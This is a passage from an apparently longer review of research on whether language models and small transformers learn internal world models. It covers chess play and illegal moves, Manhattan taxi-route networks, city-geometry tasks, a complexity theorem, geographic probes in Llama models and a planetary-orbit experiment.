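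A separate experiment supports the format explanation. *Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* found that gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model, played much better after fine-tuning when the game appeared as a single block of moves than when it was split up. A model can therefore have chess ability that some prompt formats don't reveal, so illegal moves in a chat window are weaker evidence about its internal state than they appear.

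Format doesn't explain where the ability came from, but OpenAI has disclosed a little about its training data. An appendix to OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) says that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, all between players rated 1800 or higher. Larger models in the GPT-4 family were also better at chess puzzles, before any training on puzzles. The paper doesn't give the number of games or their share of the data, and it doesn't cover gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Many people assume that model learned from a similar collection, which would fit its strength, but this is a guess.

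The most plausible account is that OpenAI's models gained their chess ability from selected games and that the format of the request determined how much of it they showed. If so, the company deliberately added chess to the training data of at least one general model. This fits the claim about emphasis, but nobody can test whether more chess data produced better play without knowing the share of chess in each model's data.

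### Reasoning models and the results for 2026

Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which lets them list the pieces or check a move. This didn't solve the problem of illegal moves in 2025. Marcus reports that the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and found that they could not keep to legal moves. Acher forced o3 into an illegal move after four moves in one game and six in another.

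*Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) gives figures from a benchmark called ChessBench. In July 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had a rating of 1149, roughly that of a casual player. It lost up to 8.5 per cent of its games by making an illegal move, and weaker models lost up to about a third that way. The figures need some caution because Claude wrote the post's summary, and the post does not say whether the models reasoned at length, used tools or saw the current position.

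A forfeit rate for whole games makes a model look less reliable than an error rate per move does. The games in Toshniwal and colleagues' data last about 75 moves, or 37 for each player. If a single illegal move loses the game, a model that forfeits 8.5 per cent of games of that length makes legal moves about 99.8 per cent of the time, the same rate as Karvonen's larger network. Even a model that forfeits a third of its games would make legal moves about 99 per cent of the time. These rates are hard to reconcile with the post's title, since a model with no usable information about the position would make an illegal move much sooner. They don't show that the models track the board, though, particularly if the benchmark displayed it to them.

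The post relies most on another result, that Claude Opus made legal moves 8 per cent of the time by itself and 73 per cent of the time when given a list of the legal moves. This test must have used different conditions from the league, where a model that made legal moves 8 per cent of the time would lose almost every game within a few moves. We also cannot attribute the whole gap to the model losing track of the pieces, because the list removes the need to apply the rules as well as the need to track the board, and it shows the model how to write a move. Even with the list, more than a quarter of the answers were illegal, which suggests that some failures had nothing to do with chess.

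### The same models with more chess data

A better test of emphasis is to add chess to the training of one general model. *Generalization or Memorization* (Tang, 2026) compared several open models on puzzles that require forcing checkmate within three moves. The models received the position, so they had to apply the rules but not track a game.

RedPajama, a general model with 3 billion parameters, gave a legal move in 19.3 per cent of positions. ChessGPT, which is RedPajama trained further on games, puzzles and chess websites, gave one in 83.7 per cent. OpenLLaMA, another general model of the same size, gave one in 5.5 per cent. A version of OpenLLaMA fine-tuned on positions and best moves reportedly reached 99.1 per cent in its developers' own test. More training on chess made a large difference without any change in the models' size or design.

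The results depended on the prompt's wording, however. When Tang told the models how many moves it would take to give checkmate, OpenLLaMA's share of legal moves rose to 20.0 per cent and RedPajama's fell to 3.1 per cent. The number of moves to checkmate does not affect which moves are legal, so these scores partly measure how well a model handles a prompt.

Tang also trained his own network, KinGPT, which has only 25 million parameters. Its training data contained only positions paired with their best moves. The version trained on 13.3 million puzzles gave legal moves in 98.5 per cent of positions and found the best move in 81.7 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent for ChessGPT. Since KinGPT can only suggest moves, Tang argues that high puzzle scores reflect pattern-matching more than an understanding of chess.

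A second version, trained on positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker copies of itself, gave legal moves in only 28.3 per cent of the puzzle positions. Tang takes this as evidence that the kind of position in the training data largely determines whether a network moves legally. But the second version trained on only 54,681 positions, about 240 times fewer than the first, and went over each several thousand times, so too little data could explain the failure just as well. Training one network on puzzle positions and another on the same number of game positions would distinguish between the two explanations.

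### Kreinin's argument: a board learned by accident

The programmer Yossi Kreinin, writing as yosefk (2025) in *LLMs aren't world models*, uses chess in a four-step argument that language models do not learn models of what their text describes.

1. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, which in this case means the moves and commentary in chess games.
2. Knowing where the pieces are would improve these predictions very marginally, if at all.
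3. Nobody uses language models as chess engines, so developers make no effort to correct this.
4. Whatever a model learns about the board, it therefore learns by accident, and we have no reason to rely on such accidents in any broad set of circumstances.

His evidence is two games. He deliberately played weak moves that a model would rarely have seen, and around move 10 the model tried to move a knight that wasn't there. When he tried again in 2025, the model lost track by move 9. He accepts that a machine can learn chess, since the best engines use machine learning, and that models pick up some facts about the world.

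The results from the specialist networks contradict the second step when it is applied to chess records. The networks were trained only to predict the next character or square, and they learned to track the pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much tracking helps prediction. In some runs, they added letters for the type of piece before a random selection of moves in training, but not in the test games. For the network trained on 15,000 games, this cut the errors about how a piece moves from 168 to 20 and reduced the loss from 4.56 to 3.99 bits per move. The letters may have helped in other ways, but a gain of 0.57 bits is far from marginal. With 200,000 games, the network already tracked the pieces without the letters, and adding them saved only 0.06 bits.

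The step is much more plausible for a general model's training as a whole. If one prediction in 10,000 were a chess move, a gain of 0.57 bits per move would average less than 0.0001 bits per prediction. Language models have read many chess games, though fewer than the "trillion" Kreinin claims, but these can still be a tiny share of the training text. The 200,000 games that were enough for Toshniwal and colleagues' network come to about 30 million tokens, or 0.0003 per cent of a training text of ten trillion tokens.

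So what Kreinin calls an accident depends on something developers can control. OpenAI selected chess games for GPT-4's training data, which also weakens his third step. A narrower version of his conclusion still holds, because a model that succeeds on one subject won't necessarily succeed on subjects that training covers less. But the same reasoning counts against his prediction that language models will never manage large code bases autonomously. He argues that this requires a model of the program, and that language models can't even track chess pieces. If tracking depends on emphasis in training, failure at a neglected game is weak evidence about programming, which developers care about a great deal.

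### Marcus's argument: models recite rules and break them

Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, and it correctly explained that only knights can jump. But in a game that a reader sent him, ChatGPT jumped a queen over a knight. He concludes that language models reproduce sentences about chess without combining them into a model of the board and the rules. He argues that they can choose common replies in the opening by statistics alone, but by the middle of the game there are too many possible positions for this to work, and they begin to play illegal moves.

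The inconsistency shows that a correct explanation of a rule is poor evidence that a model can apply it. A model can explain how a queen moves by drawing on many similar sentences in its training data. To apply the rule, it has to work out which squares are occupied at that point in the game, and training on written explanations of the rules gives it no practice in that. Karvonen's networks, by contrast, were never trained on written rules and could not have explained them, yet nearly all their moves were legal.

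An illegal move does not always mean that a model has lost track of the position. In the example that Marcus takes from Acher, o3 captured with a pawn that was shielding its own king from the enemy queen. The pawn was where o3 took it to be, and the capture would have been legal if it had not exposed the king. Toshniwal and colleagues' best network still made this kind of error more than any other, long after it had learned which piece stood on which square. A model that moves its queen through a knight may have forgotten the knight or failed to check the path. Kreinin's example, in which the model tried to move a knight that did not exist, is much better evidence that a model has lost track of the position.

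Marcus also writes that he knows of no case besides Othello in which anyone has systematically derived a world model from such a system, "not in more complicated games". Karvonen's probes and interventions on specialist chess networks, published more than a year earlier, contradict this. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, because Marcus wants a world model to be persistent and stable, like a database record that a program updates after every move. A transformer that works out the board again from the list of moves doesn't have a world model in that sense, but it can still meet the weaker definition used for Othello.

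His evidence against general models is stronger. The chatbots he describes had access to the rules and to a great many games but still made illegal moves, which is consistent with the conditional claim.

### Memorised openings or trouble with long games

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes the pattern Marcus has in mind. With a suitable prompt, ChatGPT in 2023 played at about 1000 Elo and followed the rules for 20 to 30 moves, after which its play tended to break down. It may have run out of memorised positions or been unable to keep track of so many moves. Ordinary games don't show which explanation is right, because a game becomes less familiar as it gets longer.

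Games with unusual early moves help separate the effect of game length from that of unfamiliar positions. Kreinin's opponent lost track of the position by move 9 or 10, and o3 made illegal moves after four and six moves. Those games were too short for length to be the problem, so unfamiliar positions must be at least part of the cause. OpenAI included only games between players rated 1800 or higher in the training data, which may have made this worse for GPT-4, because such players seldom make the weak moves that Kreinin used.

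A transformer can predict legal moves even late in a long game. Toshniwal and colleagues tested their network only on positions at least 51 moves into a game, and it predicted legal destinations 97.7 per cent of the time. But it needed the whole record of the game, and when a version trained on 50,000 games could look back only about 25 moves, accuracy fell from 92.9 to 86.0 per cent. A rook may stay on the same square for 40 moves, so a network without access to the early part of the record has to guess where it is.

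Carlini's puzzles vary the history while keeping the final position the same. The 2023 model did half as well when the moves leading to the position were implausible. Carlini suggests that the strange moves might have disrupted its record of the board, or that it might have inferred that the players were weak and imitated them. Karvonen's experiment with the skill vector makes the second explanation credible, but Carlini counted both illegal and poor moves as failures, so his result can't show how much of the drop each explanation accounts for. To distinguish them, researchers could count illegal and poor moves separately. They could also ask the model to name the piece on each square before it moves, both in short games with odd openings and in long games that follow well-known lines.

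## City maps: street navigation and distances between cities

Street maps allow a cleaner comparison than chess, because an experimenter can keep the city the same and change only the routes used for training. Vafa and colleagues did this in the 2024 paper that introduced their sequence tests. They used the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides and a map of 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination and the turns between them, written as compass directions such as "N" or "SW". The networks used the GPT-2 design, started with random weights and had no access to the map.

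The state of this world consists of the current intersection and the destination. That makes about 21 million states, although a network can represent the two parts separately. No simple formula describes Manhattan's streets, so a network has to learn thousands of separate facts about which turn leads where.

Vafa and colleagues built the routes in three ways. For the first set, they used the shortest path for each ride. For the second, they added random delays to the streets to imitate traffic, then found the quickest path. The third set contained random walks that started at a random intersection and followed randomly chosen streets. The table shows the best network for each set. Its last two rows come from the random-detour test also used for Othello.

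| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Top-ranked turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
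| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-path network did very well by ordinary standards. It found the shortest possible route 97 per cent of the time between origins and destinations that it had not seen paired in training. But replacing one turn in a hundred reduced its share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They asked for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced them on a blank map, adding a false street only when a route took a turn that doesn't exist. Their program chose the false street that allowed as many of the route's following turns as possible. Even the random-walk network's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. For comparison, they randomly changed directions in correct routes at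 the network's error rate. These routes gave a map much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

### Why random walks taught more of the map

Efficient routes leave out much of what a map contains. For a given intersection and destination, the shortest-path data normally show only one turn, so a network can do without learning the other legal turns, much as it could do without learning bad moves from champions' Othello games. A forced detour can also put the taxi at an intersection that isn't on any efficient route to that destination, so the network has had no training in continuing from there. Random walks include all the exits from an intersection, with many different histories and destinations.

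The amount of data explains the difference less well. On average, each street segment appears about 11,000 times in the shortest-path data and about 160,000 times in the noisy data, yet the networks trained on them had similar scores. The noisy-path network also went through its data five times, so it processed about 8.4 billion tokens in training, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk network, which had the same number of parameters and saw its data once.

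This is good evidence that coverage matters separately from the total amount of training. It doesn't fully isolate coverage, because the random-walk set had nearly three times as many different tokens as the noisy set, and training on random walks rewarded a network for listing every legal turn. Researchers could train on equal numbers of shortest paths and random walks, then add a few random turns to the shortest paths to see how much randomness the training data needs.

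The networks' activations also differ. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) measured the share of intersections that they could identify from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. It was 12.7 per cent for the shortest-path network, 17.1 per cent for the noisy-path network and 99.6 per cent for the random-walk network. The earlier probe was right 91 per cent of the time on shortest paths. Its score may be higher because it was tested on positions along typical routes, where busy intersections come up most often, while Beckmann and colleagues gave every intersection equal weight.

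### A good map, but a poor sense of position

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the random-walk network has an accurate map after all, and that its strange routes come from errors in tracking its position on that map. To represent each intersection, they averaged the activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. This gave them a direction in the activations that they could add or remove.

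In their main intervention, when the taxi was one turn from its destination, they replaced the direction representing its real intersection with the one representing another intersection, where a different turn led to the destination. The network chose the turn that was correct from the new intersection in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It chose that turn in only 8 per cent of cases when they used random intersections instead, and never without the edit. The network therefore uses the represented position to choose turns.

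The evidence that the network represents the streets is a little weaker. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction representing an intersection into the network, gave it a turn as input and checked which intersection's signal grew most. The signal for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent.

The network makes errors because it stores more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for another can exceed it, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the true one. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from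 its destination. Such states make up 5.4 per cent of those in the routes between random pairs of intersections that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map. They make up only 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary training routes, so even the random walks had a gap in coverage.

This may also explain the flyovers. If the network represents its position incorrectly, its next turns will fit some other part of Manhattan. A program that looks for a false street to make those turns legal will tend to draw a street leading to that part.

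The compression score of 0.50 is also less damaging than it looks. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection and could read the correct intersection from the activations after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The network made its errors later, during the long continuations the test requires. When they moved the destination farther away, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still represented the correct intersection at the start. The score also depends on the threshold. In Vafa and colleagues' own checks, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the score for random walks from 0.46 to 0.79.

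Strengthening the correct position signal throughout the ride raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with forced detours from 63 to 72 per cent. This supports the explanation that weak position signals cause the failures, but they may not be the only cause, since both scores are still well short of perfect. A network that fails on unusual routes is also unreliable for directions, whether or not it contains a good map. The defence applies only to the random-walk network, since the other two had poor internal maps as well as poor scores.

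Changing the training objective can also improve a network's map, even when the training routes stay the same. The method in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of equal size, both trained on random walks. A probe found the correct next intersection in 94.8 per cent of cases with this method and 81.9 per cent without it. Success with detours was almost the same, at 78.5 per cent with the method and 77.5 per cent without it. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* reports that training a network to predict several turns at once improves the network's compression score.

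### Seven tasks on the same cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, kept the world fixed and varied the questions. The world was a flat map of 5,075 real cities, each identified only by a random number. Small transformers learned to answer questions about them without ever seeing their coordinates. The seven tasks were:

- the distance between two cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
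- the angle formed by three cities
- the area of a triangle with cities at its corners
- the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners
- whether a city lies inside the shape formed by others
- whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others

When Park trained a separate network on each task, a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from every network except the crossing network, which failed to learn its task. But the networks differed in how they arranged the cities overall. The distance task produced long threads of cities, the angle task a surface, the compass task separate clusters and the inside task a diffuse cloud. Networks can therefore organise the same world very differently even when a probe recovers the coordinates from each of them.

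Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike than networks trained on one. Park compared networks by which cities each one represents as similar, using a score from 0 to 1. Some pairs of single-task networks scored as low as 0.48, while all pairs of two-task networks scored above 0.84, even when they had no task in common. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the representations of cities resembled a world map along their main directions of variation, so no probe was needed to find the map.

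The crossing task is a useful test of the conditional claim. A network trained only on crossing did not learn it, but networks did when Park paired it with any other task. Every network trained on 42 million examples in total, so pairing halved the number of crossing examples. More emphasis on a hard task may therefore help less than also training on an easier one that needs the same hidden facts. Park suggests that the easier task gives the network coordinates it can use for crossing. This agrees with the point about planted tasks that a feature gains utility when several tasks share it.

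### Adding new cities

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, by fine-tuning the seven-task network on examples of tasks it already knew. If the network used one map for all its tasks, learning the new cities through one task should have let it answer questions about them in the others. For example, a city's distances to three known cities that are not in a straight line are enough to locate it on a flat map.

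Fine-tuning on angles helped the network use the new cities in all the other tasks, but fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances. Combining distance examples with those of another task gave worse results than using the better of the two tasks alone. When fine-tuning included distances, a probe trained on the old cities placed Atlantis with errors nearly ten times as large as when it didn't.

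A network that saw Atlantis from the start of training placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location of the new cities was not the problem. Among the networks trained on a single task, the one trained on distance also had the least typical arrangement of cities. Park suggests that fine-tuning on distances stores new cities in parts of the activations that the other tasks don't use, but the evidence is a correlation from one small design. The result is another reason for caution about the inductive bias probe, which also relies on fine-tuning, because a network can use a shared map to answer questions and still fail to update that map when it learns something new.

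### Why several tasks can favour the true variables

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues may explain why solving several tasks helps. They write every hidden and observed variable as +1 or −1. Any function of such variables is a weighted sum of products, and its degree is the number of variables in its largest product. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has degree 3. They assume that a learner prefers the solution with the lowest total degree, counting both the representation it builds and the functions it applies to that representation.

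Suppose three hidden switches, z₁, z₂ and z₃, are each up (+1) or down (−1). The learner sees only three lamps:

x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₁z₂, x₃ = z₂z₃.

The first lamp shows switch 1. The second is on when switches 1 and 2 agree, and the third is on when switches 2 and 3 agree. The learner can recover the switches from

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₁x₂, z₃ = x₁x₂x₃,

at a cost of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

| Task | Degree from the lamps | Degree from the switches |
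|---|---|---|
| Is switch 3 up? | 3 | 1 |
| How many switches are up? | 3 | 1 |
| Do switches 2 and 3 agree? | 1 | 2 |

For the first task alone, working directly from the lamps has a total degree of 3, while recovering the switches first has a total degree of 6 + 1 = 7. For four different tasks that each have degree 3 from the lamps and degree 1 from the switches, the total is 12 for the direct method and 6 + 4 = 10 for the other. The learner builds the representation only once, so it becomes worthwhile when enough tasks use it. Zhang and colleagues prove that building the representation never lowers the total for a single task, but does for several tasks if using it reduces their combined degree by more than d², where d is the number of hidden variables.

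Which representation is better also depends on the tasks. In the third row, it is the lamps. Zhang and colleagues prove that if tasks were drawn evenly from all possible functions, every representation that kept all the information would be equally good on average. Their main theorem therefore gives extra weight to tasks that are simple functions of the hidden variables. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the lowest-complexity representation consists of the hidden variables themselves, possibly reordered and with some signs flipped.

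The proof requires strong assumptions. The learner must solve every task exactly and find the simplest solution, which ordinary training may not do. The observations must determine the hidden variables, and every combination of those variables must be possible in the data. Some tasks must also have degree 1, which means that their answers nearly reveal the hidden variables. This is in tension with the requirement that a world model be emergent, although Zhang and colleagues note that such tasks can be very rare and suspect that the proof can often do without them.

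Most of Park's single-task networks also represented the coordinates. This need not contradict the theorem, because a task such as distance counts as thousands of tasks in the theorem's sense. The distance to each city is a different function of the same two coordinates. Next-token prediction also combines many tasks, as Zhang and colleagues point out. This may be why networks can learn a board from a single training objective.

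The theorem also depends on the network's architecture. A function that is simple to write as a product may be hard for a particular network to compute. Zhang and colleagues prove that the result still holds if functions keep the same order of complexity when built from the network's building blocks. They also prove that with other building blocks, the simplest representation can scramble the hidden variables.

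They illustrate the problem using networks that learn curves such as x². The usual ReLU units compute straight lines with a bend, so a network made of them can fit the curve closely where it has data but predicts poorly outside that range. Replacing half of the units with units that compute x or x² greatly improved predictions beyond the training range. The task and the data were the same, so the improvement came from the architecture.

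### Latitude and longitude inside language models

Park's cities were only numbers, whereas language models are trained on text about real places. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2 models' activations on the places' names. The probes also worked on places left out of the probes' training data, which many people took as evidence that the models had learned a map of the world.

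Li and colleagues object that word counts already contain a rough map, and they name this study as one to which the objection could apply. The idea is older than large language models. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 paper by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains how this can happen. Simple word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, capture the strongest patterns in a table of how often words occur together. If towns lie along a single road and each is mentioned most often with its neighbours, one of the strongest patterns in their table rises steadily from one end of the road to the other, so a weighted sum of a town's numbers gives its approximate position. The paper shows that a linear probe can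 read any continuous hidden variable, such as location, that shapes these counts.

Even words that aren't about geography can give clues to a place's location. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) looked for words whose vectors were most similar to those of place names in particular parts of the world. British spellings such as "organising" were associated with places farther east, and the names of American universities with places farther west. A place name's similarity to a single word could correlate at up to 0.45 with the place's coordinates. A probe could combine many such clues into a map even if the model had no separate representation of location.

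Part of the map found in the taxi networks can come from the data alone. Beckmann and colleagues predicted the coordinates of intersections from the trained network's activations and explained 98.8 per cent of the variation in both latitude and longitude. In an untrained network, the same method still explained about 53 per cent for one of the coordinates. Routes through neighbouring intersections often have similar origins and destinations, so even random weights can preserve a rough map.

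Other evidence suggests that language models represent more than associations between place names, but it concerns small arrangements of objects. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". They found directions in its activations for relations such as above and left, and report that changing these directions changed the model's answers. However, the sentences stated the relations, so a probe could succeed by detecting the word "above".

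The evidence that the directions combine like real ones is also mixed. If they did, adding the direction for "above" to the direction for "left" should give the direction for "above and left". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between the sum and the direction for "above and left" averaged only 0.40 in the full activations, but 0.99 after Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to a few main dimensions.

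The co-occurrence objection is compatible with language models having a map, because they receive words one after another, not a table of counts, and still have to extract the geography during training. The objection does show that a rough map is easy to learn. A place needs only two coordinates, which stay fixed, and a very large number of sentences contain clues to them. The conditional claim predicts success in such a case, so the probes of Gurnee and Tegmark provide little evidence about whether the same models can follow a chess game.

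Researchers could test how much a model relies on its map by changing a city's represented position and asking about distances, directions and neighbouring countries. If the answers all changed to match the new position, the model would be using the same map for all three kinds of question. Researchers could also teach a model about an invented town through its distances from known cities, as Park did with Atlantis, and then ask which direction to travel to reach it.

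## Positions on a line and planets in orbit

The counter on a line, used earlier to explain the four tests, comes from a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues. They trained networks on random legal moves along lines of two to five squares, then tested each network with the inductive bias probe.

This case comes closest to changing only a task's difficulty. The number of squares varies, while the three moves, the rules and the sequence length of 100 moves stay the same.

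### Adding squares to the line

The networks scored well on the shortest lines and worse as the line grew. Peter Chang, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that the networks had a fairly good bias towards the true state with two or three squares but began to diverge from it on longer lines. On five squares, every network's top-ranked move was still legal 100 per cent of the time. The table gives the probe scores for that line. R-IB measures how well a network treats histories that end on the same square alike, and D-IB measures how well it tells different squares apart.

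| Architecture | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.749 | 0.803 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.785 | 0.864 |

The perfect record on legal moves is weak evidence that a network tracks the square, because "stay" is legal on every square. The training loss would be better evidence, but Vafa and colleagues don't publish it, so a low score could mean either that a network never tracked the square or that it did but didn't use it for the new task.

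Longer lines are harder partly because a network has to look further back in the sequence of moves. On two squares, the last move other than "stay" determines the position. On three, "right, left, right" could end on square 2 or square 3, depending on the earlier moves.

A network also has less need to distinguish the squares on a longer line. With two or three squares, each square has its own set of legal next moves. With five, squares 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same moves, so a network could group them together. The transformer did confuse these squares more than others, with a D-IB of 0.626 for pairs that share their legal moves and 0.710 for pairs that don't. But its overall score would have risen only from 0.677 to 0.710 if it had separated every pair as well as it separated those with different legal moves. Grouping can't explain the low R-IB at all, since two histories that end on the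 same square always allow the same moves. The fine-tuned transformer must have been responding to something else in the histories, perhaps their length or most recent moves.

The fall in the scores fits the claim that networks form world models of easier tasks, but two other things change as the line gets longer. Tracking the square reduces the loss by less, as calculated earlier, so emphasis falls too. The probe also becomes harder. A network can answer correctly without knowing the position when every square has the same label, which happens in half of the random labellings with two squares but only one in sixteen with five. Scores for untrained networks at every length would show how much this matters, but the published ones cover only the line of five.

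### Why the transformer did worst

The LSTM scored far better than the transformer, even though the line has the same number of squares for every network. How easy a task is therefore depends partly on the network's architecture.

In the other four architectures, the running summary can be a single number that goes up by one for "right" and down by one for "left". A transformer has no such running total. It can add up the moves with attention, which takes weighted averages over the whole list. If "right" counts as 1, "left" as −1 and "stay" as 0, then after 90 moves a difference of one square in position changes the average by only 1/90. The transformer has to detect that small difference and account for the length of the list. Vafa and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the transformer was consistently the weakest.

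The networks also differed in size. The transformer had 12 layers, while the RNN and the LSTM had two each on this task. A larger network may be more likely to pick up irrelevant features from 100 labelled examples. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Mamba networks had 24 layers and did better than the transformer.

Pretraining did improve the transformer's R-IB, raising it by 0.215, about as much as it did for the RNN. But the transformer was the only network whose D-IB fell. This disadvantage may not carry over to other tasks, since in Othello the pretrained transformer was much better than the RNN at judging which player had more discs.

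### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues chose planets for their main experiment because the history of astronomy separates good prediction from a deeper explanation. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where the planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and the planet,

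F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to tides and cannonballs, about which Kepler's ellipses say nothing.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and wrote each system as a list of positions at regular intervals. The interval was one week in half the lists and six months in the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens, making 25 passes through the data.

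Its predictions on new solar systems were very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect match. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet hasn't moved. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about a thousand times smaller.

The inductive bias probe gave a very different result. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets, each with an invented quantity that depended on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

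### Five samples and five wrong laws

Force is a simple function of the state, so Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict it. They first used the planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points on each orbit. The transformer predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. They had scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest had length 1. This removed the masses from the problem, so the transformer needed only the direction of the Sun and the planet's relative distance from it.

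For a larger test, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 one-planet systems. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The program could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. It fitted the transformer's predictions for five samples of 1,000 points.

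| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The formulas are good evidence that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't show that the network contains five other laws. Vafa and colleagues read too much into them when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. According to their appendix, the samples were selected at random from one test set. If the predictions follow no short formula, the search will return a poor fit each time, and the fit will depend on which points are in the sample.

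Another difficulty is that the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its path hardly depends on that mass. The simulation ignored the pull between planets, and no planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so the positions contained almost no information about the planets' masses. The researchers partly solved this by supplying two true forces from each test system, from which a network could infer the missing constant.

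They trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, so that both bodies move noticeably, but it did no better. The search returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which correctly falls with distance but is still the wrong law.

### Forces without a label

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with three general reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, with the Sun at the origin, and gave an "outcome" for ten of them. The models had to fill in the others without being told that the outcomes were forces.

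A model that guessed the inverse-square law would have had to find only one constant for each planet. In the published example, the outcome times the squared distance is 0.0212 at both of the first two labelled points. Yet most predictions were poor. For o3 and Gemini, the search found a force that was proportional to one of the masses and did not depend on distance.

The training data for all three models included a great deal about Newton's law, so the test depended on whether they would recognise it in an unlabelled column of numbers. Training text often states the law but rarely presents it in this form. The test also used only five solar systems per model, and Vafa and colleagues warn against comparing its formulas with those from the specialist transformer. A second prompt that labelled the outcomes as forces would show whether the models failed to recognise the law or failed to calculate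 with it.

### Predicting an orbit without forces

The specialist transformer trained on an enormous number of examples of a single subject, so the emphasis on that subject, measured by frequency alone, could hardly have been greater. But training rewarded it for predicting positions, which doesn't require working out forces.

Kepler's method shows how to predict them without forces. An ellipse has a half-length a, an eccentricity e (how elongated it is) and an orientation. If T is the time the planet takes to go round, and t is the time since its closest approach to the Sun, then

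2πt/T = E − e sin E

gives an angle E. Measured from the Sun along the ellipse's long and short axes, the planet's position is

x = a(cos E − e), y = a√(1 − e²) sin E.

A network that estimates these few quantities from the planet's earlier positions can calculate any later position directly. Vafa and colleagues used this equation to generate their training data, so their program could produce positions consistent with Newton's law without calculating a force.

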